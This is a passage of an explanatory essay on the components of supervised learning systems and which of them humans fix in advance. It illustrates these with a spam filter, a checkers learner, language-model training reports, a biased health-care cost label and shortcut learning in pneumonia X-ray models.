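# The six components of a supervised machine-learning system and which of them humans fix in advance

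## What are the six components of a supervised learning system?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs whose behaviour comes partly from data rather than entirely from a programmer. In supervised learning, its most commonly studied form, a program receives examples that each pair an input with the desired output, and uses them to construct a rule for new inputs. Standard applications include spam filtering, credit approval and handwriting recognition.

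A supervised learning system can conveniently be divided into six components: the training data, the data representation, the target function, the hypothesis space, the learning algorithm and the performance element. Dietterich (1996), in *Machine Learning*, traced the behaviour of such a system to the framework the programmer provides and the experience that comes afterwards. Asking whether an AI system can improve itself soon raises the questions of what that framework contains and whether a program could set it instead of the programmer.

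### A spam filter in six parts

A spam filter sorts incoming email into an inbox and a junk folder. In *CS 391L*, a machine-learning course at the University of Texas at Austin, Mooney describes the problem by its task, measure, and experience. The task is to categorize messages as spam or legitimate, the measure is the percentage of messages classified correctly, and the experience is a database of emails, some of them labeled by people. To build a working filter from this description, someone has to settle six things.

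The *training data*, collectively called D, are the examples the learner uses to produce the finished filter. The learner is the program that runs during training. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the label, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail.

The *data representation* is the form in which an email reaches the learner. Suppose x consists of three numbers, each either 1 or 0. The first, x₁, is 1 if the message contains the word "free", x₂ is 1 if it contains "invoice", and x₃ is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book. A real filter would use thousands of words, but it would still lose any information its representation omits. In this example, a friend's message about a free afternoon and a scam about free money from that friend's hijacked account both become (1, 0, 1), so no later step can tell them apart.

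The *target function*, f, is the mapping that the system is meant to learn. Here it assigns the correct verdict to every possible email. Nobody knows f, and if someone could write it as a program, there would be no need to learn it. Abu-Mostafa, whose Caltech lectures use a bank's credit decisions as their example, marks it "unknown" in his diagram of the learning problem. The learner instead uses a measurable substitute, which consists of the labels and a loss function. The loss function is a formula for how far a prediction is from the label. A common choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))², where y is the label and h(x) is the prediction.

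The *hypothesis space*, H, is the set of all functions that the learner could possibly output. Let it be the set of weighted sums

h(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

Each choice of the three weights, or parameters, gives one hypothesis h. The set of these hypotheses, H, leaves out many sensible rules. Suppose the filter junks any message that scores above 0.5, and the right rule for mail from strangers is to junk a message that contains exactly one of the two words. Then w₁ and w₂ must each exceed 0.5 while their sum must not, which is impossible. The representation contains all the information the rule needs, but more data would not help because the rule is not in H.

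The *learning algorithm*, A, is the procedure that uses the data to select one hypothesis from H. Mooney teaches a simple one, least mean squares (LMS). For each example, it computes the error, y − h(x), and then adds c · error · xᵢ to each weight wᵢ, where c is a small constant called the learning rate. In this example, all weights start at zero and c = 0.1. The first message is from a stranger and contains the word "free", with x = (1, 0, 0) and y = 1. The prediction is 0, the error is 1, and w₁ rises to 0.1. The second is from a colleague who writes that they are free for lunch, with x = (1, 0, 1) and y = 0. The prediction is 0.1, the error is −0.1, and the weights move to w₁ = 0.09 and w₃ = −0.01. After many passes over these two emails, w₁ approaches 1 and w₃ approaches −1, so the stranger's message scores near 1 and the colleague's near 0. The weight for "invoice" stays at zero because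 neither message contains the word.

The *performance element* is the part that uses what the learner has produced to do the task. Here it is a line of code that moves a message to the junk folder when h(x) exceeds 0.5. A programmer chose the 0.5, and LMS does not change it. A shop worried about losing a customer's order could raise it to 0.9, which would change the filter without changing h.

In symbols the whole process is h = A(D): the algorithm goes to work on the data and out comes a hypothesis. The formula is shorthand, since it hides most of what A needs. *Learning to Teach* (2018) spells out the conventional case, in which a learning algorithm takes three inputs (the training data, the class of functions and the loss function L) and outputs the function with the smallest total loss on the data:

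h = the member of H that minimizes Σ L(y, h(x)), summed over all (x, y) in D.

LMS approaches that minimum in small steps. For large neural networks, the algorithm usually stops before reaching the minimum, so the choice of A also affects which h results.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Several of these terms are older than the systems they now describe. In the 1970s, at least three fields (adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence) were building programs that learned, and they sometimes used different words for the same problem. At Stanford, Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1977) proposed a common scheme in *A Model for Learning Systems*, with a different set of six components. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), in the Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology, described the scheme at length.

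In the Stanford scheme, an *instance selector* picks a training example from the environment, and the *performance element* produces an output for it. A *critic* compares that output with a standard of performance; it may also locate the source of an error and recommend a repair. The *learning element* translates the recommendation into specific changes to the performance element's rules or parameters. All these parts communicate through a shared data store, the *blackboard*.

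The remaining component, the *world model*, matters most here. It is the "fixed conceptual framework" within which the system operates, and it contains the task definition, the representation of inputs and outputs, the form that learned information may take, the learning methods, and the standard that the critic applies. A learning system cannot alter its own world model, but its designer or a second learning system stacked on top of it can.

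The same article's example of a linear pattern classifier, which closely resembles the spam filter above, shows how much the world model contains. A human trainer supplies the examples, the critic computes the difference between the output and the known answer, and the learning element adjusts the weights by LMS. The world model contains everything else: the assumptions that feature vectors suit the patterns and that a linear classifier suits the problem, the performance measure, and LMS itself. In newer terms, these are the data representation, the hypothesis space, the loss function and the learning algorithm. The learner can change only the weights. The Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology article urges designers to make the world model's assumptions explicit, because many of them are hidden inside the other components.

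The phrase "performance element" remained in use for decades; MIT's *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004) still pairs it with a learning element and a critic. "Target function" is in the list because of a later source, *Machine Learning* (1997) by Mitchell, one of the Stanford group. Mitchell defined learning as improvement at a task T, by a measure P, through experience E. He treats the design of a learning system as a series of choices: the training experience, the target function, the representation of that function, and the algorithm that approximates it. The Stanford scheme lists the parts of a system, while Mitchell lists design choices, which raises the question of who makes them.

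### Other ways to count

Six is one convenient count among several. Abu-Mostafa draws five boxes: an unknown target function, training examples, a hypothesis set, a learning algorithm and a final hypothesis (which he writes as g rather than the h used above). He treats only the hypothesis set and the algorithm as components of the solution, and calls the pair the "learning model". The target and the examples come with the problem. For example, a bank's records of past customers exist before anyone designs a learner.

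Jung's *Components of Machine Learning* (2019) lists three components: data, a hypothesis space and a loss function. Jung treats features and labels as design choices within the data. For example, a photograph of a mountain with a lake can be labeled with the hiking time to the summit or the water temperature, depending on the app being built. Jung doesn't list the algorithm separately, but does discuss how the choice of loss makes minimization easy or hard. The course slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* also list three components, but theirs are hypothesis space, risk (the loss over the training set) and optimization. The slides treat data as something the learner receives. In writing on AI alignment, Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* lists four components: a search space, a training dataset, a performance metric and an optimization algorithm.

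| Component | Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology | Mitchell | Abu-Mostafa | Jung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | what the instance selector supplies | training experience | training examples | data |
| Data representation | in the world model | part of the representation choice | no separate box | features, within data |
| Target function | task and standard, in the world model | target function | unknown target function | labels and loss function |
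| Hypothesis space | in the world model | representation of the target function | hypothesis set | hypothesis space |
| Learning algorithm | learning element, with its method in the world model | learning algorithm | learning algorithm | no separate entry |
| Performance element | performance element | outside the four choices | no separate box | no separate entry |

None of these works has exactly the six components used here. The nearest match is *applied machine learning as a search problem*, from the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery. It lists the framing of the problem, the observations, the preparation of the data, the representational form of the model, the algorithm and the performance measure, and says there is much more. Its list has no performance element.

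The sources differ mostly in how they group the components, and the best grouping depends on the purpose. Jung's three components are enough for comparing algorithms. For understanding who controls a system, it helps to list two choices separately whenever different people might make them. The data representation and the hypothesis space get separate entries because one team may decide how text becomes numbers while another designs the network that receives them. The performance element is also listed separately because whoever sets the threshold in the spam filter can do so without knowing anything about LMS.

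### Loss, evaluator, budget and stopping rule

The six-component list does not list every decision separately. The loss function, for example, belongs with the target function f, because the learner gets information about f only through the loss and the labels.

The evaluator is the test or score that determines whether a change to a system counts as an improvement. It differs from the loss, though people often confuse the two. The spam filter minimizes squared error on D, but its owner may care about how many legitimate messages it loses in a month. The evaluator also can't simply reuse the training examples, because a program that memorized every email in D and called all other mail legitimate would have a perfect score on D and catch no new spam. The textbook section *Learning Issues* gives the usual remedy, which is to keep some examples out of training and measure the predictions on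 those. It adds that even this only approximates the real goal, performance on future tasks. Someone also has to choose the test examples and the score.

The computing budget constrains nearly everything else. Jung observes that the hypothesis space must be rich enough to contain a good predictor and small enough to search efficiently, and how small that is depends on the hardware. The stopping rule can be so short that it is easy to overlook. In Mooney's version of LMS, it is the opening line, which repeats the loop until the weights converge. A different rule, such as stopping after ten passes over the data, could yield a different h from the same D, H and update formula.

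Research on self-improving systems has begun to list some of these items separately. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats update rules, schedules and stopping as one axis of possible change, and the machine model and its memory as another. It distinguishes both from how an agent chooses among modifications to itself, which is the evaluator's role. In the six-part scheme, the stopping rule is part of the learning algorithm, while the evaluator and the budget are not part of any component.

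### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

In the textbook case, programmers fix all six components before training starts. "Fixed" can mean three things here, which are easy to confuse because they coincide in that case.

A component may be *constant during the run*. The spam filter's weights change with each email, while the learning rate c stays at 0.1. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design training algorithms, uses this sense when it describes a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given. Many training programs lower the learning rate during the run, but the schedule for lowering it stays constant.

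A component may be *chosen by a person* rather than by a program. Riddle (1998), in course notes on learning concepts from examples, attributes H to the human designer's choice of representation. In other cases, a program makes part of the choice. Suppose a script trains the spam filter three times, with the learning rate c held constant at 0.01, 0.1 or 1 in each run, and keeps the version that does best on held-out mail. The program selects the learning rate, but a person chose the three candidates and the score used to compare them. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) makes the same point about larger automated searches, such as those for network architectures, which optimize within spaces that humans specified.

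Finally, a component may be *beyond the learner's influence*. The Stanford world model is fixed in this sense because nothing the learner does will change it, although the designer may rewrite it. Training data show how this sense can differ from the others. In what *Learning Issues* calls active learning, the learner works out which examples would be most useful and acts to obtain them. Even if a person wrote the rule for choosing them, the resulting data set depends on the learner's progress.

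Arguments about self-improvement go wrong when they confuse different senses of "fixed". If an architecture stays constant during every training run, that is no evidence that a person chose it, and even if a person did, that is no evidence that a program could not have. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write learning as h = A(B, E), where E is experience and B is the inductive bias, meaning everything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. They note that conventional systems typically have B specified in advance, and they define recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system autonomously improves B and revises the mechanism that updates it. A system could meet that definition and still hold B constant during every training run, provided that it rewrites B between runs. The harder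 question is who or what chooses B between runs, and whether the system's own results can affect that choice.

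## What changes when a system learns, and what stays fixed?

In the textbook case, training changes only the parameters. The checkers program in Mitchell's textbook, for example, has only seven, so a reader can follow a whole update by hand. A large language model has billions, and its developers also change several other components between stages of training.

### A checkers learner with seven numbers

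The program plays black and learns from games against itself. Its designer must first decide what it should learn. One option is a function, which Mitchell calls ChooseMove, that takes a board and returns a move. Another is a function V that takes a board and returns a number, which is higher for boards that are better for black. To choose a move with V, the program scores the board that each legal move would produce and plays the move with the highest score.

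Mitchell's design uses V, which is the easier choice given the training data. To learn ChooseMove from examples, the program would need boards labeled with the correct move, which Mooney suggests taking from records of expert play. Games the program plays against itself don't provide those labels, but each game's result is already a value of V: 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

For a board in the middle of a game, V equals the value of the final board that perfect play by both sides would reach. This definition is exact but unusable in practice, because computing V means searching every possible continuation. The learner instead builds an approximation, V̂.

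The data representation reduces a board to six counts. In Mooney's order, they are black pieces (x₁), red pieces (x₂), black kings (x₃), red kings (x₄), black pieces that red can take on its next turn (x₅) and red pieces that black can take (x₆). The hypothesis space is the set of weighted sums

V̂ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅ + w₆x₆,

and the learning algorithm is LMS, the same rule that trained the spam filter. With η for the learning rate and V_train for the label, it replaces each weight wᵢ with

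wᵢ + η(V_train − V̂)xᵢ.

The constant w₀ counts as the weight of an extra feature, x₀, that always equals 1.

Suppose that w₀ is 0, the other six weights are (5, −5, 10, −10, −2, 2), and the board is (3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0). Then

V̂ = 0 + 15 − 10 + 10 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 13.

Mitchell's rule sets the label for a mid-game board, V_train, to the program's current estimate, V̂, of the next board on which it is the program's turn. Only finished games get their labels from the rules of checkers. Mooney explains that estimates near the end of a game are more accurate at first, and that repeated training gradually improves the estimates for earlier boards.

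The error is 20 − 13 = 7. With η = 0.01, each weight changes by 0.07 times its feature.

| Feature | Value on this board | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (x₀) | 1 | 0 | +0.07 | 0.07 |
| Black pieces (x₁) | 3 | 5 | +0.21 | 5.21 |
| Red pieces (x₂) | 2 | −5 | +0.14 | −4.86 |
| Black kings (x₃) | 1 | 10 | +0.07 | 10.07 |
| Red kings (x₄) | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
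| Black pieces threatened (x₅) | 1 | −2 | +0.07 | −1.93 |
| Red pieces threatened (x₆) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the new weights, the same board scores 0.07 + 15.63 − 9.72 + 10.07 − 1.93 = 14.12. This closes 1.12 points of the 7-point gap between the old score and the label.

Some of these changes look wrong to a checkers player. A red piece now lowers black's score by 4.86 points rather than 5, and a threatened black piece lowers it by 1.93 rather than 2. The score was too low, so LMS raised the weight of every feature present on the board, including those that are bad for black. LMS can correct this only by training on other boards, where the errors are different.

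Even this one update can change how the program plays. Suppose black can move to a board where no piece is under threat, (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), or to one where each side has a piece under threat, (3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1). Both boards score 15 under the old weights, but under the new weights the first scores 16.05 and the second 16.12, so the program now chooses the second. The move selector, which is the performance element, still runs the same code.

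### What the seven numbers cannot do

Everything else in the program stays as the programmer set it: the six counts, the weighted sum, LMS, η, the rule that produces labels, and the move selector.

The first is about trading pieces. A player who is ahead usually gains from an even trade, since a lead of two pieces to one is more decisive than three to two, while a player who is behind usually wants to avoid one. Leaving kings and threats aside, an even trade removes one black and one red piece, so it changes V̂ by −(w₁ + w₂) on every board. Whatever the seven numbers are, V̂ therefore rates a trade the same whether black is ahead or behind.

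The other example is the learning rate, η. An LMS update multiplies the error on the board it uses by 1 − ηS, where S is the sum of the squared features, including x₀. On the board above, S is 16 and the error shrinks to 84% of its size. At the start of a game, each side has twelve pieces, so S is 1 + 144 + 144 = 289. With the same η of 0.01, the update multiplies the error by −1.89, so the new prediction misses in the opposite direction by nearly twice as much. Mooney says that LMS converges under suitable assumptions, and a small enough learning rate is one of them. A programmer could lower η or divide the counts by twelve, but the learner can't make either change.

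### Samuel's program and its second learner

Mitchell's checkers example derives from a program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. One version of Samuel's program could change its list of board features, which is fixed in Mitchell's example. The Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology analyses this version as two learning systems, one inside the other.

The inner learner tunes the coefficients of a weighted sum of board features. It takes boards from a prepared list, each paired with the "book move" that experts recommend. For each board, it ranks the plausible moves by its current scores, then adjusts the coefficients so that the book move ranks above the others. The labels are moves, so these data would suit ChooseMove, but the program uses them to learn a scoring function for boards.

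The outer learner's performance element is the whole inner learner. The outer learner evaluates how well the inner learner does with the current features and replaces those that are not useful with others from a predefined list. The inner learner then tunes the coefficients for the new set.

A feature swap could solve the trading problem. One suitable feature is black's lead divided by the total number of pieces, (x₁ − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂). When black leads three to two, this feature equals 1/5, and an even trade raises it to 1/3. When black trails two to three, the same trade lowers it from −1/5 to −1/3. With a positive weight on this feature, the program can favour trades when it is ahead and avoid them when it is behind. However long the program runs, the outer learner can find this feature only if a person has put it on the list.

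The Encyclopedia article uses Thomas Kuhn's term "paradigm shift" for this kind of change. The term somewhat overstates what happens in Samuel's program, because the inner learner's new vocabulary for describing boards consists only of words that a person had already written down.

The outer learner also has a world model, the framework it must take as given. This contains everything in the inner learner's world model except the choice of features, which the outer learner can change. It also contains the list of allowed features and the standard for judging the inner learner. A third learner could in principle adjust these, and a fourth could adjust the third. The article places the designer above the top layer as the final critic and notes that designers already work in much the same way when they watch a learning system on chosen examples, criticize it and change its settings. According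 to the article, nobody in 1978 had carried layering as far as the model allows.

### The general form of stacked learning

Stacked learning has a compact general form, usually called bilevel optimization. Let θ stand for the parameters that the inner learner adjusts and φ for the settings that it must take as given. In Samuel's program, θ is the set of coefficients and φ is the choice of features. For any φ, the inner learner looks for

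θ*(φ) = the θ that minimizes L_train(θ, φ),

where L_train is the loss on the training data. The outer learner looks for

φ* = the φ in Φ that minimizes L_val(θ*(φ), φ),

where L_val is the validation loss, measured on examples that the inner learner did not use, and Φ is the set of settings that the outer learner may try. Architecture search fits this form when φ describes the shape of a neural network, and a learned optimizer fits it when φ describes the update rule.

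The two levels need separate data, as the spam filter and its evaluator did. If the outer learner could choose the number of features and minimized training loss, leaving a feature out would never help, because the inner learner can always give a useless feature a weight of zero. Leaving one out can lower validation loss, but validation loss becomes a less reliable guide as the outer learner tries more settings. Choosing six features from a list of ten, for example, allows 210 possible sets. If the outer learner compares all of them on a small number of boards, the best-scoring set may come first partly by luck.

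Using the formula can take a lot of computation, because the outer learner has to run the inner learner to evaluate each φ. Comparing 210 feature sets takes 210 training runs, which is quick for a model with seven weights but impractical for a large language model. Samuel's outer learner reduces the work by looking for useless features in the current set instead of trying every combination. Because the inner learner usually stops short of the exact minimum, its starting weights and stopping rule also affect the result, and either can become part of φ.

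The outer learner leaves Φ, the validation examples, L_val and its own search procedure fixed. Another learner could choose Φ or the search procedure, but letting a learner choose L_val is harder. If φ could include the definition of L_val, the outer learner could get a perfect score by picking a loss that is always zero, so some standard for judging the search has to be set outside it.

### A language model in the same six parts

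A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The companies behind the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so the best examples are smaller, fully open models. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) document one such model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and release its data mixtures, its training code and the weights from every major stage of training.

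Instella-MoE is a 27-layer transformer, the standard kind of neural network for text, with 16 billion parameters. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts. In 26 of the layers, a small router sends each token to 6 of 64 sub-networks, called experts, and two more experts process every token. As a result, only 2.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. Much of the design follows DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

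Its training began with pretraining on a very large body of text. Several shorter stages followed, some to extend the base model and some to turn it into an assistant that reasons before it answers.

| Component | In pretraining | Who set it | In later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7.1 trillion tokens from eight open collections of web text, mathematics, code and other material | Other groups built the collections; the Instella team selected them | New data at each stage, down to 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning |
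| Data representation | DeepSeek-V3 tokenizer with a vocabulary of 128,896; inputs of 4,096 tokens | DeepSeek made the tokenizer; the team adopted it and set the input length | Same tokenizer; inputs of up to 65,536 tokens |
| Target function (labels and loss) | The next token, plus a smaller loss for one token further ahead | The team chose the losses; the text supplies the labels | Example answers, then preferred answers, rewards for following instructions and the probabilities of teacher models |
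| Hypothesis space | A 27-layer transformer with 16 billion parameters | The team, building on DeepSeek's designs | Nearly the same network, with changes for longer inputs |
| Learning algorithm | AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 4,096 sequences per update | The team | Lower learning rates; a different procedure for reinforcement learning |
| Performance element | Code that picks tokens from the model's scores | The team for its own tests; later, whoever runs the model | Untrained; settings differ between training and testing |

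During pretraining, the learner predicts, measures the error and adjusts the weights, as the checkers learner does, but on a much larger scale. Each update uses about 16.8 million tokens, so 7.1 trillion tokens allow roughly 420,000 updates. People still set the overall learning rate, but unlike LMS, the update rule AdamW also scales each weight's step by a running record of its recent gradients (the slopes that show how the loss responds to that weight). This makes the size of a step less sensitive to the scale of the inputs, a sensitivity that caused the checkers learner's trouble on the opening board.

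The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. It ends near 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for that token.

A rule separate from AdamW makes some of the changes during the run. The router has a bias for each expert, and this rule adjusts the biases between updates so that no expert gets too much or too little of the work. Here too, learning changes numbers within a structure that people designed.

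### What people change between stages

The later stages keep most of the network but replace much of the rest of the system. Mid-training uses about 100 billion tokens, with more science, mathematics and reasoning. The team trained three versions on slightly different mixtures and averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 80.9 on the team's set of benchmarks, while the three versions scored between 79.1 and 79.7. The averaged model went on to the next stage, so that stage started from a hypothesis that no single training run had selected.

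Long-context training then extends the input from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. This requires new settings for how the network encodes each token's position, and the team also removes the part that predicts a token further ahead. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on about 2.9 million worked examples of questions and answers.

The target function changes most in the last stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two answers. Here, the preferred answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. No person judged the individual pairs, so the labels depend on the assumption that the larger model answers better. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that satisfy instructions a program can check.

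In the final stage, two teacher models score the student model's answers. The model produced by reinforcement learning scores answers to prompts about following instructions, and a frozen copy of the DPO model, from which the student started, scores the rest. The checkers program also took its labels from its own predictions, but those labels changed with every update, while the labels here stay fixed because the copy is frozen.

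The learning rate falls by a factor of 5,000, from a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 8 × 10⁻⁸ in DPO. That caused a problem like the one on the checkers board. Liu and colleagues found that DPO converged but made the model less accurate on benchmarks. They suspected the balancing mechanism, which spread work between experts and had settings suited to the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. During DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with balancing on and 5% with it off. Without balancing, DPO improved the quality of the model's answers while preserving its reasoning.

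The learner could not have made this repair because it could not change the balancing rule. The training loss did not reveal the fault either. People noticed it because they also checked benchmarks and compared the model with a conventional network that didn't have the problem, and they then changed a setting.

The performance element can change without any learning. To generate answers for reinforcement learning, the team used a temperature of 1.0, which means the code samples tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. To test instruction following during that stage, the team used 0.6, which favours the likelier tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another fully open model family, in which users can choose with each request whether the model reasons before answering. The model uses the same weights in both modes.

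### Outer learners in language-model training

Much of the work on Instella-MoE fits the two-level formula, with people as the outer learner. To choose the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, the team trained versions of the model on 200 billion tokens each and compared them. A version with an added gate averaged 50.33 on benchmarks, against 49.86 without it. A further change, to the connections between layers, raised the average only from 50.33 to 50.38, but it increased training speed by 12.7%, so the team kept it. People chose to count speed as an improvement, although L_val as the formula defines it does not include speed.

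In one stage, programs helped choose the training data. Near the end of supervised fine-tuning, the model answered a set of held-out questions. A second model judged the answers and described what training data might help with each mistake. A third, larger model turned these descriptions into weighted search queries, and the search supplied most of the mathematics and code examples in a final set of 512,000 examples. Training on this set gave an average benchmark score of 74.37, compared with 72.85 for the same number of examples drawn at random. Each score comes from a single run, so some of the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance.

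This is Samuel's arrangement with a much larger list. The outer system diagnoses the inner learner's weaknesses and picks replacements from a pool that people assembled. People also fixed the number of examples and limited this process to mathematics and code. Unlike in Samuel's system, the diagnosis is written in ordinary language, so nobody had to list the possible weaknesses in advance.

The cost of inner runs limits this approach, because a large model is too expensive to train 210 times just to compare settings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training of its fully open 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to the base model.

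For the shorter training stages, the Olmo team tested candidate settings directly. In supervised fine-tuning, it trained with four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then took about 12 hours to evaluate and merge the results. For pretraining, it used smaller models as stand-ins. It made decisions about data with models of up to 1 billion parameters and developed the overall recipe on models of up to 7 billion before applying it to the largest one.

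Small models often do no better than random guessing on hard benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it got the answer right. The outer search therefore minimized a substitute for the target loss, using small models in place of the intended large one. Such a search will choose a setting that helps small models even if it harms large ones.

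Even the plan for a single run can change. The learning-rate schedule for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was designed for 5 trillion tokens, but the team stretched its second half to cover 5.93 trillion. For the larger model, the team cut the schedule short at 5.5 trillion. In both cases, people chose the stopping point based on data and schedule, not on a test of whether the weights had converged.

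Different people often make these choices. The Olmo report credits 14 contributors with architecture, infrastructure and training methods and 10 with acquiring data for the base model, and only four people are on both lists. The tokenizer derives from one that OpenAI made, and the previous Olmo generation also used it.

Some of the choices have no single best answer. Instella-MoE's score on a set of school-level mathematics problems fell from 77.1 to 62.8 after long-context training. The team tried four data mixtures to repair this. The one it chose raised the score to 81.5 but lowered the average on a test of long documents from 83.9 to 79.4. An outer learner could have made the same choice only if someone had first specified how many points of long-document performance to give up for each point gained in mathematics.

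## Who decides what is to be learned and how the result is used?

Someone also has to choose the labels before training starts. People often want a function whose outputs nobody can label, so they train on labels for another function and hope the two are close.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial version of this software.

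The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the program. Nobody can label a patient with that benefit, because it is the difference between the patient's health with the program and without it, and each patient experiences only one. The health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer measured need as a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which insurance claims record. The inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

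The researchers compared the scores with the later health and costs of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well, and patients with similar scores had similar later costs regardless of race. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrollment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed the difference in health.

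Both findings can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and mistrust of the health system. A learner that predicted costs perfectly would still underestimate Black patients' needs, and more training data would only bring it closer to a function that predicts cost instead of need.

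The researchers tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores in the third of the data kept out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
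| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models score reasonably well on each of these measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The right label depends on what the program is for, so we can't determine it from the data.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the new label includes health and the test counts health conditions. Neither the label nor the test measures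 how much a patient would benefit from the program.

### A pneumonia detector that recognized hospitals

Even a good label does not determine which rule the learner will find. The loss compares predictions with labels only on the training examples, so a rule can score well by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the disease. This is usually called *shortcut learning* when the rule fails in places where the cue is missing or means something else.

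In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept images from a third source, Indiana University's hospital network, for testing. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unwell to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, a program labeled images from the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

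The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images pooled from the two, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The pooled figure is misleading even for the two training hospitals. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, while NIH supplied about 80% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, therefore got most comparisons right, with an AUC of 0.861.

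A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an image came from. Another network, trained to do this, identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training hospitals. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

That alone does not show that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against assuming that a model relies on the information it contains. Zech and colleagues tested for this reliance more directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

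| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is strong evidence that the network used the hospital's identity, because the researchers had made that identity more informative and changed little else. The evidence for a drop in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals for the two results overlap.

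At these two hospitals, knowing where an image came from helps predict its label, so the network reduced its loss by using that information. Relying on it becomes a fault when someone uses the network to find the sick patients within one hospital or takes it to a new one, and the loss contains no information about either plan. Two hypotheses can also score equally well on the training hospitals but differ at other hospitals.

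Newer models still have this problem. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites models that learned to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from the cables of heart monitors visible in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes other cues that are not obvious to people and so are hard to remove by inspecting the images.

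One remedy is to remove the unwanted information from what the model has learned. The 2026 review reports an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a large model for microscope images of tissue. Zhang filtered the model's output so that a second program could no longer easily identify which hospital an image came from. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The model's accuracy on that test therefore depended very little on the information Zhang removed. The review cautions that filtering can also remove useful information, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are as well as in their equipment. Someone who knows the medicine therefore has to decide which differences the model should ignore.

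### Who sets the target for a language model?

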